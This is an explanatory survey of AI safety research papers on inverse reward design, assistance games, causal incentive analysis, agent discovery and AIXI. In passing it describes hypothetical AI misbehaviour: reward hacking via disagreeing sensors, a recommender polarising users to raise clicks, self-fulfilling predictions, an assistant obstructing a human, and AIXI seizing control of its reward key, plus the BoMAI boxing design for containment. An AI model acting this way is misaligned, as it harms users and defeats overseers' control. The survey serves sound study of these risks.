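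In two easy conditions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain and the researchers drew the proxy at random. One had an explicit lava indicator that was always zero in training, as in Alice's story. The other tested reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend. The robot had two sensors that agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A literal robot may head for the lava. The pessimistic robot trusts both sensors equally and goes where they agree.

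The two harder conditions had no indicator for lava. Each square produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, she fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 samples. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise the three known terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

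Inverse reward design reliably kept the robot out of lava in the easy conditions and did about as well with raw numbers. Every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier forces each lava square into one of the known categories, so a path may well contain a lava square labelled "target". The robot must also reason about uncertainty through a non-linear step.

The results may slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers picked their planner after comparing variants on the same feature encodings used in the easy conditions. No human designer took part, so the experiment doesn't test whether people write proxies the way the model describes. The paper lists further limits: inference requires repeated planning, rewards must be linear in the features, and the designer's errors follow a simple random pattern, whereas real designers may err systematically.

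### How far these papers are from ideal agents

Neither paper computes the exact solution it defines, except in tiny cases such as the paperclip game. Their experiments, on small grids, test approximations that need less computation than the best joint policy in an assistance game or the exact posterior in inverse reward design. Work on ideal agents such as AIXI also tends to define the best behaviour first and look for approximations later, so the two differ partly in degree. They also differ in kind, because a program could solve a finite assistance game with a fixed number of steps by listing every plan, just as it could solve chess, whereas no program can compute AIXI.

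NeurIPS accepted both papers although their problems were intractable to solve exactly and their algorithms worked only at toy scale. This bears on what the common account says about tractable solutions. If the referees wanted a runnable algorithm, a rough approximation was enough. A later section covers what they wrote about the two papers.

### Making the exact solution cheaper

The first big improvement came at ICML two years later, when Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) got rid of the coordinator's huge list of rules in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. POMDP methods plan backwards from the last step, so at any point they have already computed how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so she can pick the action that works out best given those responses. The algorithm therefore needs to consider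 only her best action for each θ.

A robot plan consists of an action a_R now and a further plan for each action the human might take. The value of such a plan is

V(s, θ; plan) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a_H of { Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V(s′, θ; next plan after a_H) },

where the sum runs over next states. Malik and colleagues prove that this change keeps the solution optimal. It also handles imperfect humans. In place of the maximum, the algorithm can average over her actions according to how likely she is to take each one, provided that those chances depend on how good the actions are.

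They tested it on a cooking task. The human wants one of several recipes, and at each step each player prepares one ingredient or nothing. With two ingredients and six recipes, the coordinator would have 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 actions at every step, and the new method has 3. The time to find an exact solution fell accordingly:

| Recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
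| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. An approximate version handled larger kitchens, including one with about 10¹⁰ states.

With exact solutions to larger games, Malik and colleagues could study how the players behaved. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. She starts with tomatoes if she wants soup, and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich, which doesn't need tomatoes. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but the robot infers that she wants a sandwich because she would have picked tomatoes for soup, so it makes one. The optimal pair always produced the right meal, while a robot that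 used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning made the wrong one up to half the time.

The teams' success depended largely on how the human behaved. In games with four recipes, teams succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the human taught the robot in this way, even if she made mistakes. When she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was rational and about 40 per cent if she was not. The researchers ran only a preliminary pilot to test whether real people teach robots this way, and called the results encouraging.

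### A house in Minecraft

For years, researchers tested assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an ICML paper, tested one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In the game, a human builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that has not seen the plans tries to help. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with more than 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain one point each time a block is correctly placed or removed, and lose one each time this is done incorrectly.

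They fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, rather than looking for the best pair of policies. This again gives a POMDP. A policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, could easily build a house when given the plans, but it was almost useless as an assistant because it had to learn both to guess the goal and to act on its guess from the same noisy reward. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing.

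AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman play in Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth, but an assistant knows neither, because both depend on the human's goal. The new network therefore also predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions. The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on 1,000 houses that were not in the training set:

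| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One attempt to make PPO work rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the human from building in order to place the blocks itself.

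They also compared eight models of the human with recordings of five people. Two of the models assumed that people pursue their goal almost optimally, and one of these resembled the noisily rational human in the off-switch game. Both predicted people's actions very badly. The noisily rational model finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 per cent. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions much better but built too slowly, and a model that combined imitation with planning matched people best. The assistants trained with the two near-optimal models performed worst.

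The earlier toy experiments could hardly have shown this. When a simulated human follows the theory the robot assumes, the experiment can't show that the theory describes people badly. The small games also didn't show that a standard learning algorithm would master the building task itself but fail at assistance.

Finally, 16 people each built the same house several times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed a misplaced block or two, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them.

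The study is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants outside toy problems. It is weaker evidence for the safety argument, because it measures helpfulness and does not test whether the assistant would accept shutdown. It also drops part of the original theory by using a fixed human model, which makes the human part of the environment, so training does not work out how the human should teach the assistant. The study does not directly compare assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots from people's ratings, which its authors hope assistance games will replace. They describe how to apply the method to language models, but only as future work.

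### Exact and guaranteed solutions in 2026

Two papers from July 2026 returned to theory. In one, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) write that general assistance games are still too hard to solve while a robot is running, but they find a class of games that is easy to solve, in which the human's first informative action can reveal her goal completely.

The example has two block shapes, A and B. At one step, someone who wants A must put the next block at the side, while someone who wants B can put it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability b and assumes that a person who wants B picks each spot half the time. After seeing a block at the side, its probability for A becomes b / (b + (1 − b)/2), or 2b/(1 + b). If b was 0.25, this is 0.4. For any b below one third, the robot still considers B more likely, and a human who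 wants A can do nothing at that step to stop it from building B.

A robot does better if it expects to be taught. It reasons that someone who wants B would put the block on top to rule out A, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal solution in their class of games. They tested the method on the block-building task.

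Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, asked instead what an efficient algorithm can guarantee. In their version, the human's preference may change every round. She sees it and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive the same reward. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ (about 30 billion) pairs of policies. They give algorithms that run in polynomial time and, over many rounds, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

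The 63 per cent guarantee comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each human action, and the human picks whichever entry suits her current preference. Each new entry helps less when the list already has good ones, and efficient methods with this guarantee are known for problems of this type. The two players must also learn to coordinate, so the human's algorithm rarely changes its plan and the assistant's adapts quickly when it does.

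This kind of guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which real people won't do. The preprint's main text has proofs and algorithms but no experiments. If its authors submit it to a machine learning conference in that form, the decision will help show whether a paper with algorithms can be accepted without experiments.

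## Causal incentive analysis: tests read off a diagram

A computer needs a number for every payoff and probability to solve an assistance game. Researchers who work with causal influence diagrams study what they can learn about an agent's incentives without those numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines four properties that a variable can have for an agent and gives a test for each that a person can do by hand. AAAI accepted the paper, which has definitions, theorems and examples but no experiments.

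### The diagram

A causal influence diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility, and other relevant variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. If the arrow points to a decision, the agent observes the first variable before deciding. The arrows never form a loop. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility.

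The paper's main safety example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. Its arrows are:

- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The designers want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests. They don't want it to use polarising posts to make her clicks more predictable.

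The paper attaches no numbers to this example, but some invented ones help. Suppose that ten posts get this many clicks:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 4 | 2 |
| Polarising posts | 3 | 6 |

The user starts out calm. Ordinary posts keep her calm, and polarising posts agitate her with probability 0.8. Polarising posts get 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 clicks on average, against 4 for ordinary posts. The system will polarise her, even though a calm user likes those posts less.

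### Four questions about a variable

A variable X has *value of information* if the agent would do better by observing X before deciding. The test adds an arrow from X to the decision and compares the best expected utility with and without it. It applies only to variables that the decision doesn't influence, since otherwise the new arrow would create a loop.

A variable X has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the agent's decision. The agent does not have to observe X itself, because X may influence something it does observe.

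A variable X has positive *value of control* when the agent would do better if it could also choose how X behaves. If the recommender could set the user's mood directly, it would make her agitated every time and get 6 clicks instead of 5.4, so her influenced opinions have positive value of control.

*Instrumental control incentive.* Does the agent's own decision affect its utility by way of X? Here the definition uses a hypothetical within a hypothetical. Let X_d be the value that X would have taken if the agent had decided d. Now keep the agent's actual decision but replace X with X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility, given what the agent observes:

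E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

In the example, if the system showed the user polarising posts but she had the opinions she would have had after ordinary posts, she would stay calm and click 3 times instead of 5.4. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. If polarising posts also strained her eyes without affecting her clicks, the system would have no such incentive on her eyesight, because the strain would be only a side effect.

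### The tests

Each test asks whether the diagram contains a certain kind of path:

| Property of X | The diagram allows it if there is |
|---|---|
| Value of information | an open path between X and a utility that the decision influences |
| Response incentive | a directed path from X to the decision, after pruning |
| Value of control | a directed path from X to a utility, after pruning |
| Instrumental control incentive | a directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

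A directed path follows the arrows in the diagram. A path is open if information can travel along it given what the agent already knows, even if that means going against some arrows. Pruning removes the arrows from observations to the decision when those observations could never help the agent.

An earlier preprint, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), shows how a path closes, using the example of a fitness app that recommends how much to eat. Physical activity affects both the user's fitness and her step count, and the app estimates walking distance from the step count alone. The step count is useful because it is a clue to her activity. Once the app has the step count, the walking distance adds no information. In general, observing a common cause or a variable in the middle of a chain closes the path through it.

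By contrast, a path through a common effect is closed until the agent observes the effect or something downstream of it. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and normally neither is evidence about the other. But someone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar.

The 2019 preprint turns these rules into a search. The search first marks the decision and everything the agent observes except X. It then starts at a utility that the decision influences and follows the arrows backwards. It may turn forwards at an unmarked node, and it may turn back at a marked node that it reaches while moving forwards. If it can reach X, the diagram allows X to have value of information.

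### Tracing the recommender

In the recommender diagram, pruning removes nothing, because the model of the user's opinions is a useful observation. The tests give these answers:

| Variable | Information | Response | Control | Instrumental control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | n/a | no | yes | yes |
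| Clicks | n/a | n/a | yes | yes |

The worrying path is posts → influenced opinions → clicks, which runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the utility. Her original opinions have value of control because the system would gain if she arrived already agitated, but they have no instrumental control incentive because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the original user. The utility then depends on the posts and the model, with no arrow from the influenced opinions, so the worrying path is gone. With the numbers above, the model describes a calm user and predicts 4 clicks for ordinary posts and 3 for polarising ones, so the system shows ordinary posts. It could still agitate her, but doing so would not increase its reward.

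### Soundness and completeness

The tests are sound, so if the required path is missing, the agent lacks the incentive whatever the numbers are. The proof for instrumental control takes two lines. Without a directed path from the decision to X, the decision can't change X, and without one from X to a utility, changing X can't change the utility. In either case, replacing X with X_d doesn't change the expected utility.

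The tests are also complete, which means that whenever the path exists, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. For instrumental control, one such choice makes every variable along the path copy the one before it and sets the final utility to the copied value. The agent chooses 1 and gets 1, but it would get 0 if X took the value it would have had after a decision of 0. Because the tests are complete, no test that uses the diagram alone can be sharper.

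A missing path proves that the incentive is absent, but a path in the diagram shows only that the incentive is possible. Suppose the user clicks on ordinary posts 4 times and polarising posts 3 times, whatever their opinions. The diagram might still include an arrow from opinions to clicks because the designers couldn't rule out an effect, but the incentive would be absent.

Completeness is harder to prove for value of information. An open path shows that X can be statistically related to the utility, but an agent may learn how well it will do without learning how to do better. A farmer who hears that grain prices have doubled knows she will be richer, but may still have no reason to change when she harvests. The test dates from 1998 and its soundness was already known, but Everitt and colleagues believe theirs is the first correct proof of completeness. They point out that the criterion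 in an attempted proof from 1999, read literally, fails on one of their own examples.

In that fairness example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this invented population, race influences which school students attend, school influences their education, and gender has no effect on grades. The diagram allows a response incentive on race, through the school, but none on gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that some students would have received a different prediction if that attribute had been different.

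The designers can remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the predictor. But this gives race positive value of information, which it did not have while the school was visible. If the predictor later gained access to race through some unexpected correlation, it would use that information.

### Quick to check, hard to draw

The search needs to follow each arrow at most once in each direction, and pruning takes one search per observation. A laptop could check a diagram with thousands of variables almost instantly. On the scale of difficulty from the first section, the tests are as tractable as anything in this literature and far easier than planning in an assistance game.

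The hard part is drawing the diagram, since a person has to get the arrows right before using the tests. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose the agent's inputs and objective. They also note that the tests can't compare the strengths of two incentives, and that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. Another limit they list is that the theorems cover only one decision, which is enough for a classifier or for the choice of a whole policy in an MDP, but not for several agents that react to each other.

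So the paper contains an algorithm intended for use, but no experiment. Because AAAI is a general AI conference, its decision, like IJCAI's on "The Off-Switch Game", does not refute the strong form of the common account.

### From two preprints to AAAI

*Agent Incentives* combines two earlier manuscripts. The 2019 preprint by Everitt and colleagues defined an "observation incentive" and an "intervention incentive". The AAAI paper calls these value of information and value of control, the names decision theorists had long used.

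One application in that preprint was a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its answers turn out right. If people read its answers, the system can increase its reward by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. A respected system might predict that a company will fail, frighten off its investors and so make the prediction come true. The diagram shows this as a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward.

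Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy in which a coin toss decides what happens to each answer. On heads, people read it and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads it and the system is rewarded for accuracy. Each outcome removes a different arrow in the diagram, so the system never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do so.

The 2019 definitions had a flaw in that they covered what an agent would like to do or know, even if it had no way to do or know it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gave two examples. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of bringing it about, and a pilot would have an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. The paper therefore introduced response incentives and "control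 incentives", which take into account what the agent's decision can actually depend on or affect.

That version appeared at SafeAI, a workshop at AAAI. A year later the main conference published the combined paper, with control incentives renamed instrumental control incentives. The definitions and proofs changed between the preprints and the conference paper, but no version has an experiment, so AAAI's referees almost certainly did not require one. Everitt and others' related analysis of reward tampering also began as a 2019 preprint and was published in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal.

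### Finding the agents

If the diagram is wrong, the tests can give wrong answers without any sign of error. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave an example in 2019. In actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic forecasts how much reward each action will bring and an actor takes the action with the best forecast. Because the critic is trained only to forecast accurately, someone might reasonably draw a diagram in which it is the only agent. No path then runs from its forecast through the reward to its utility, so the test finds no incentive for the system to influence the reward, even though the system as a whole learns to obtain reward.

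*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find the right diagram by experiment. It starts from the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change its size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it reaches the chosen side only with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse chooses right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability only 0.3, and a mouse that knows about the change chooses left. It also switches to left if the ice instead gets so slippery that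 it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

To record such changes, Kenton and colleagues add a second variable for each original one. The new variable, called a mechanism, stands for the rule that sets the original. The mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese are all mechanisms. The method then has these steps:

1. Pick two variables, hold all the others fixed, and change the first. If the second responds, draw an arrow.
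2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the effects of the first mechanism's variable on everything downstream and see whether the response persists. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice. It wants a good position only as a means.
3. Also cut the effects of the responding variable. A real decision rule stops adapting when the decision has no consequences.
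4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label the variable that responds a decision and the variable that it responds to a utility.

The method finds two agents with different utilities in actor-critic learning. This result explains what was wrong with Christiano's diagram, but it doesn't give the right answer about incentives, because the tests in *Agent Incentives* are for a single agent. Kenton and colleagues leave a version for several agents to future work.

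A theorem guarantees that the method recovers the correct diagram under five strong assumptions. Among other things, agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, with the agents' knowledge. The definition of an agent also has some odd consequences. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but a thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have designed it differently for such a heater. Similarly, the process that trains a reinforcement learning policy is usually an agent, while the finished policy, whose behaviour is frozen, is usually not.

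Kenton and colleagues also found a problem with the remedy for the recommender. In practice, engineers usually train a click model on past behaviour. Polarising posts had already agitated some of the users in those records, so the model could predict something like 5.4 clicks for such posts instead of 3, and the system would polarise people after all. The AAAI paper had warned in its text that the model must predict what the original user would click on. But the same diagram fits both kinds of click model, so the test gives the same result for the safe system and the unsafe one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust the tests only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. This seriously restricts the AAAI paper, whose lead author was among Kenton's co-authors.

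### "Almost irrelevant"

Zachary Kenton announced the work in a forum post, *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022). In the comments, Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, objected that the method works only after someone has divided the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables, which nobody has done for a physical system. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and concluded that "we don't really have any full procedure for 'identifying agents'". He thought the definition mainly shows how hard the task is.

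Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division. He pointed to an appendix showing how such a division arises naturally when the same situation repeats many times. He suggested that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers.

Another commenter asked how much computation the method would need. Kenton, who had not looked into it closely, guessed that the time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow this way, but the published algorithm may also have to try every setting of the remaining variables for each pair. With 20 two-valued variables, that would be 380 × 2¹⁸, or about 100 million comparisons. The paper mentions that more efficient methods exist under extra assumptions.

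In the same thread, Everitt wrote that the main value of this line of work is conceptual clarification, and that whether practical causal inference algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". Yet the abstract presents the first causal discovery algorithm for finding agents. According to Kenton's post, the paper formally defines agency in terms of causal discovery, so it could not have omitted the algorithm. This is a simpler explanation than a wish to please referees, so the algorithm's presence is weak evidence of what referees demanded.

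The publication route also provides little evidence. The paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023 and then in the journal track of AAAI 2024. That track presents work that a journal has already accepted, so the AAAI appearance doesn't count as a second success in conference review.

### A measure that runs

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) took up the practical problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Matt MacDermott and Everitt had both worked on *Discovering Agents*, and the new paper openly discusses the earlier method's faults. That method leaves open what counts as a mechanism, so it can find an agent in one version of a model and none in an equivalent version. It also gives a yes or no answer where a matter of degree seems more fitting. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as theoretical and their own method as "straightforward to implement".

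Their idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They measure how much it helps. For a single decision, suppose an agent with goal U chooses option d with probability

π_β(d) = exp(β · E[U | d]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′]),

where the sum runs over all options d′. This is the noisily rational human of the off-switch game, except that a larger β now means fewer mistakes. The measure, called MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness), takes the β that predicts the observed behaviour best and compares it with a random guess among n options:

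MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D)] − log(1/n).

In one example, a mouse that can see the cheese moves towards it 80 per cent of the time, with utility +1 for getting it and −1 otherwise. The best prediction, at β = log 2, also gives 80 per cent. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and a random guess scores log ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, because β may be negative and MEG measures only how unlikely the performance is to be an accident.

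MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero for anything the agent can't affect. For an MDP, they find β by repeatedly solving a softened planning problem and adjusting β until the predicted utility matches the observed one. If the goal is unknown, the algorithm also searches over utility functions, for example with a small neural network. This search may stop at a local optimum, so the result is only a lower bound.

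The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 gridworld in which the agent must reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. The researchers made a good policy act at random more and more often, and the score fell towards zero as expected. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When the algorithm could choose the goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares.

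MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may well be intractable in much larger problems. Choosing the variables is a deeper difficulty. Any system that acts predictably looks fully directed at its own actions, so measuring a chatbot against the text it writes would reveal nothing. If researchers leave out the variable a system really pursues, its score will be misleadingly low.

NeurIPS accepted this paper in 2024. It has a definition, theorems, an algorithm and a gridworld, so it closely fits the common account, and it shares an author with both of the more abstract papers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the papers do different kinds of work. People naturally want to compute a measure, whereas a gridworld adds little to a proof about all possible diagrams.

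### World models from behaviour

Incentive analysis starts with a causal model and works out what a good agent would do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, an oral presentation at ICLR in 2024, Jonathan Richens and Everitt worked in the other direction, from an agent's good performance to the causal model it must have learned. They proved that if an agent chooses nearly optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its choices. For an optimal agent, the reconstruction is exact, apart from rare special cases.

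A small example shows how the proof works. An agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and scores 1 if its choice suits the weather. An observer wants to know p, the probability the agent assigns to rain. She tells the agent that, with probability q, somebody will force the day to be dry, and she raises q until the agent leaves the umbrella at home. The chance of rain is then (1 − q)p, and the agent switches when this falls to one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. She can also find the diagram's arrows by forcing other variables and watching whether the switching point moves.

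The theorem concerns what an observer could extract from the agent's choices under a great many changes, so it doesn't imply that an engineer could find a recognisable model inside the agent. The original result also requires that the decision doesn't influence the variables that matter for utility, as carrying an umbrella doesn't influence the weather. This condition covers prediction but excludes most of what a robot does. A 2025 NeurIPS paper extended the result to mediated tasks, in which the decision does influence those variables.

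A companion result, *General agents need world models* (ICML 2025), uses a variety of goals instead of changes in the environment. Richens, Everitt and two colleagues show that an agent which can reliably achieve many multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. She asks the agent to bet on whether 100 presses will open it more than k times, and varies k. If a competent agent changes its bet at around k = 70, its estimate of the chance must be about 70 per cent. The longer the sequences of steps an agent can handle, the more accurate its predictions must be.

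Both papers are mostly theorems and proofs. Each also includes a procedure for extracting the model and a small simulation on randomly generated environments, so neither refutes the strong form of the common account. But the simulations are a minor part of the work, and they could not establish a claim about every sufficiently capable agent. If ICLR and ICML referees wanted something runnable, a small amount was enough.

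## Ideal Bayesian agents that cannot be run

AIXI combines a prior over all computable hypotheses with the kind of exhaustive planning that would play perfect chess. No program can compute its choices, so even a small simulation cannot run it exactly. If referees required something runnable, papers about AIXI and its relatives should have fared worst in this literature.

### A prior over all programs

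The prior comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Take a universal computer, which can run any program, and give it a program made of coin tosses. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. Short programs are more likely to come up, so patterns with short descriptions get more probability. Suppose the shortest program that prints 1010… forever has 20 bits, and the shortest that prints fifty pairs of 10 and then only zeros has 35. After 100 digits, both programs match the digits seen, but the 20-bit program has 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times the weight of the 35-bit one, so the next digit is much more likely to be 1.

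In theory this prior predicts extremely well. Leike and Hutter cite a bound for data from any computable source. If a predictor given the source in advance would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E.

### From prediction to action

AIXI also has to act. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept e (an observation and a reward) after a given history and action. AIXI averages over every environment whose probabilities some program can approach from below:

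ξ(e₁ … e_t | a₁ … a_t) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁ … e_t | a₁ … a_t).

The weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. At time t, AIXI then chooses

a_t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + γr_{t+1} + … ) · ξ(e_t … e_m | past, a_t … a_m).

The sums run over percepts and the maxima over actions, in time order, up to a final step m. AIXI considers every possible future, averages over what it can't control, and assumes it will choose well later.

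The mixture ξ has to come last in this formula, because the agent must choose every action without knowing which environment it is in. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) prints the sum over environments near the front, which would let later choices depend on the true environment. Suppose the agent makes one idle move and then presses one of two buttons, and a hidden coin toss has determined which button gives a reward of 1. The agent's expected reward is at most 0.5 (ignoring discounting), but the formula gives 1 when the sum is near the front.

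### How far AIXI is from a program

Leike and Hutter's paper, which appeared at UAI in 2015, proves that AIXI is uncomputable with an argument similar to the one for the halting problem. If a program computed AIXI's choices, another program could serve as an environment that runs a copy of AIXI and compares the copy's actions with the agent's. The reward is 0 until the agent first acts differently from the copy, and 1 at every step after that. Because this environment has a program, AIXI gives it some weight w above zero. AIXI always acts like its copy, so it receives no reward and its expected reward falls almost to zero. But deviating would be worth at least w, so once AIXI's expected reward has fallen below w, the best action is to deviate. This contradicts the assumption that the program computes the best action.

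Leike and Hutter found two obstacles to approximating AIXI with a program that guesses and revises. The first is that if two actions have exactly the same value, a program that keeps refining its estimates may switch between them forever. Accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best solves this problem.

The second obstacle is that AIXI's original definition for an infinite future counts rewards only in futures that never end, and some of its environments may stop. Suppose one action pays 1 and then the world ends, while another pays 0.01 once and the world continues without further reward. The original definition prefers the second action. Leike and Hutter replaced it with one that counts every reward received. Their results place the agents as follows:

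| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its (never-ending) environment | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI, original definition | at most two levels higher | at most one level higher |
| AIXI, revised definition | at most one level higher | limit-computable |

"Higher" means above limit-computable in a hierarchy where each level assumes a machine with an oracle for the halting problem of the level below. With some choices of universal computer, even the nearly optimal version of the original AIXI is not limit-computable.

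The revised, nearly optimal AIXI therefore meets the standard that Leike and Hutter set for a perfect agent, but only just.

### Optimal by whose prior?

AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. Researchers had conjectured that it would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews work showing that a bad universal prior can prevent this, including Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which appeared at COLT in 2015. For example, a prior might give most of its weight to worlds in which any unfamiliar action leads to zero reward forever. AIXI would then never try anything unfamiliar and never discover its mistake. The prior would still be universal, because the choice of universal computer determines which programs are short.

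At UAI in 2016, Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter showed that an agent that explores by Thompson sampling approaches optimal behaviour in general environments. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. It therefore sometimes tests hypotheses that AIXI would dismiss. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another exploring agent, which is limit-computable and whose average shortfall from optimal reward tends to zero.

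### An agent that has no use for the outside world

AIXI's main safety problem is that it might be too good at maximizing its reward. Its hypotheses include the true one, that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If it came to assign this hypothesis high probability and could find a way to seize control of the key, it would do so and give itself the maximum reward forever.

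Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a variant called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that should lose any incentive to pursue such plans. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back replies and rewards. It acts in episodes of m steps, and in each episode it tries to maximize only the reward from that episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI can influence the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then that episode's reward can no longer increase.

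An appendix describes the room's design. The operator sits in a glass box inside two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. The authors think a nation or a large company could afford this.

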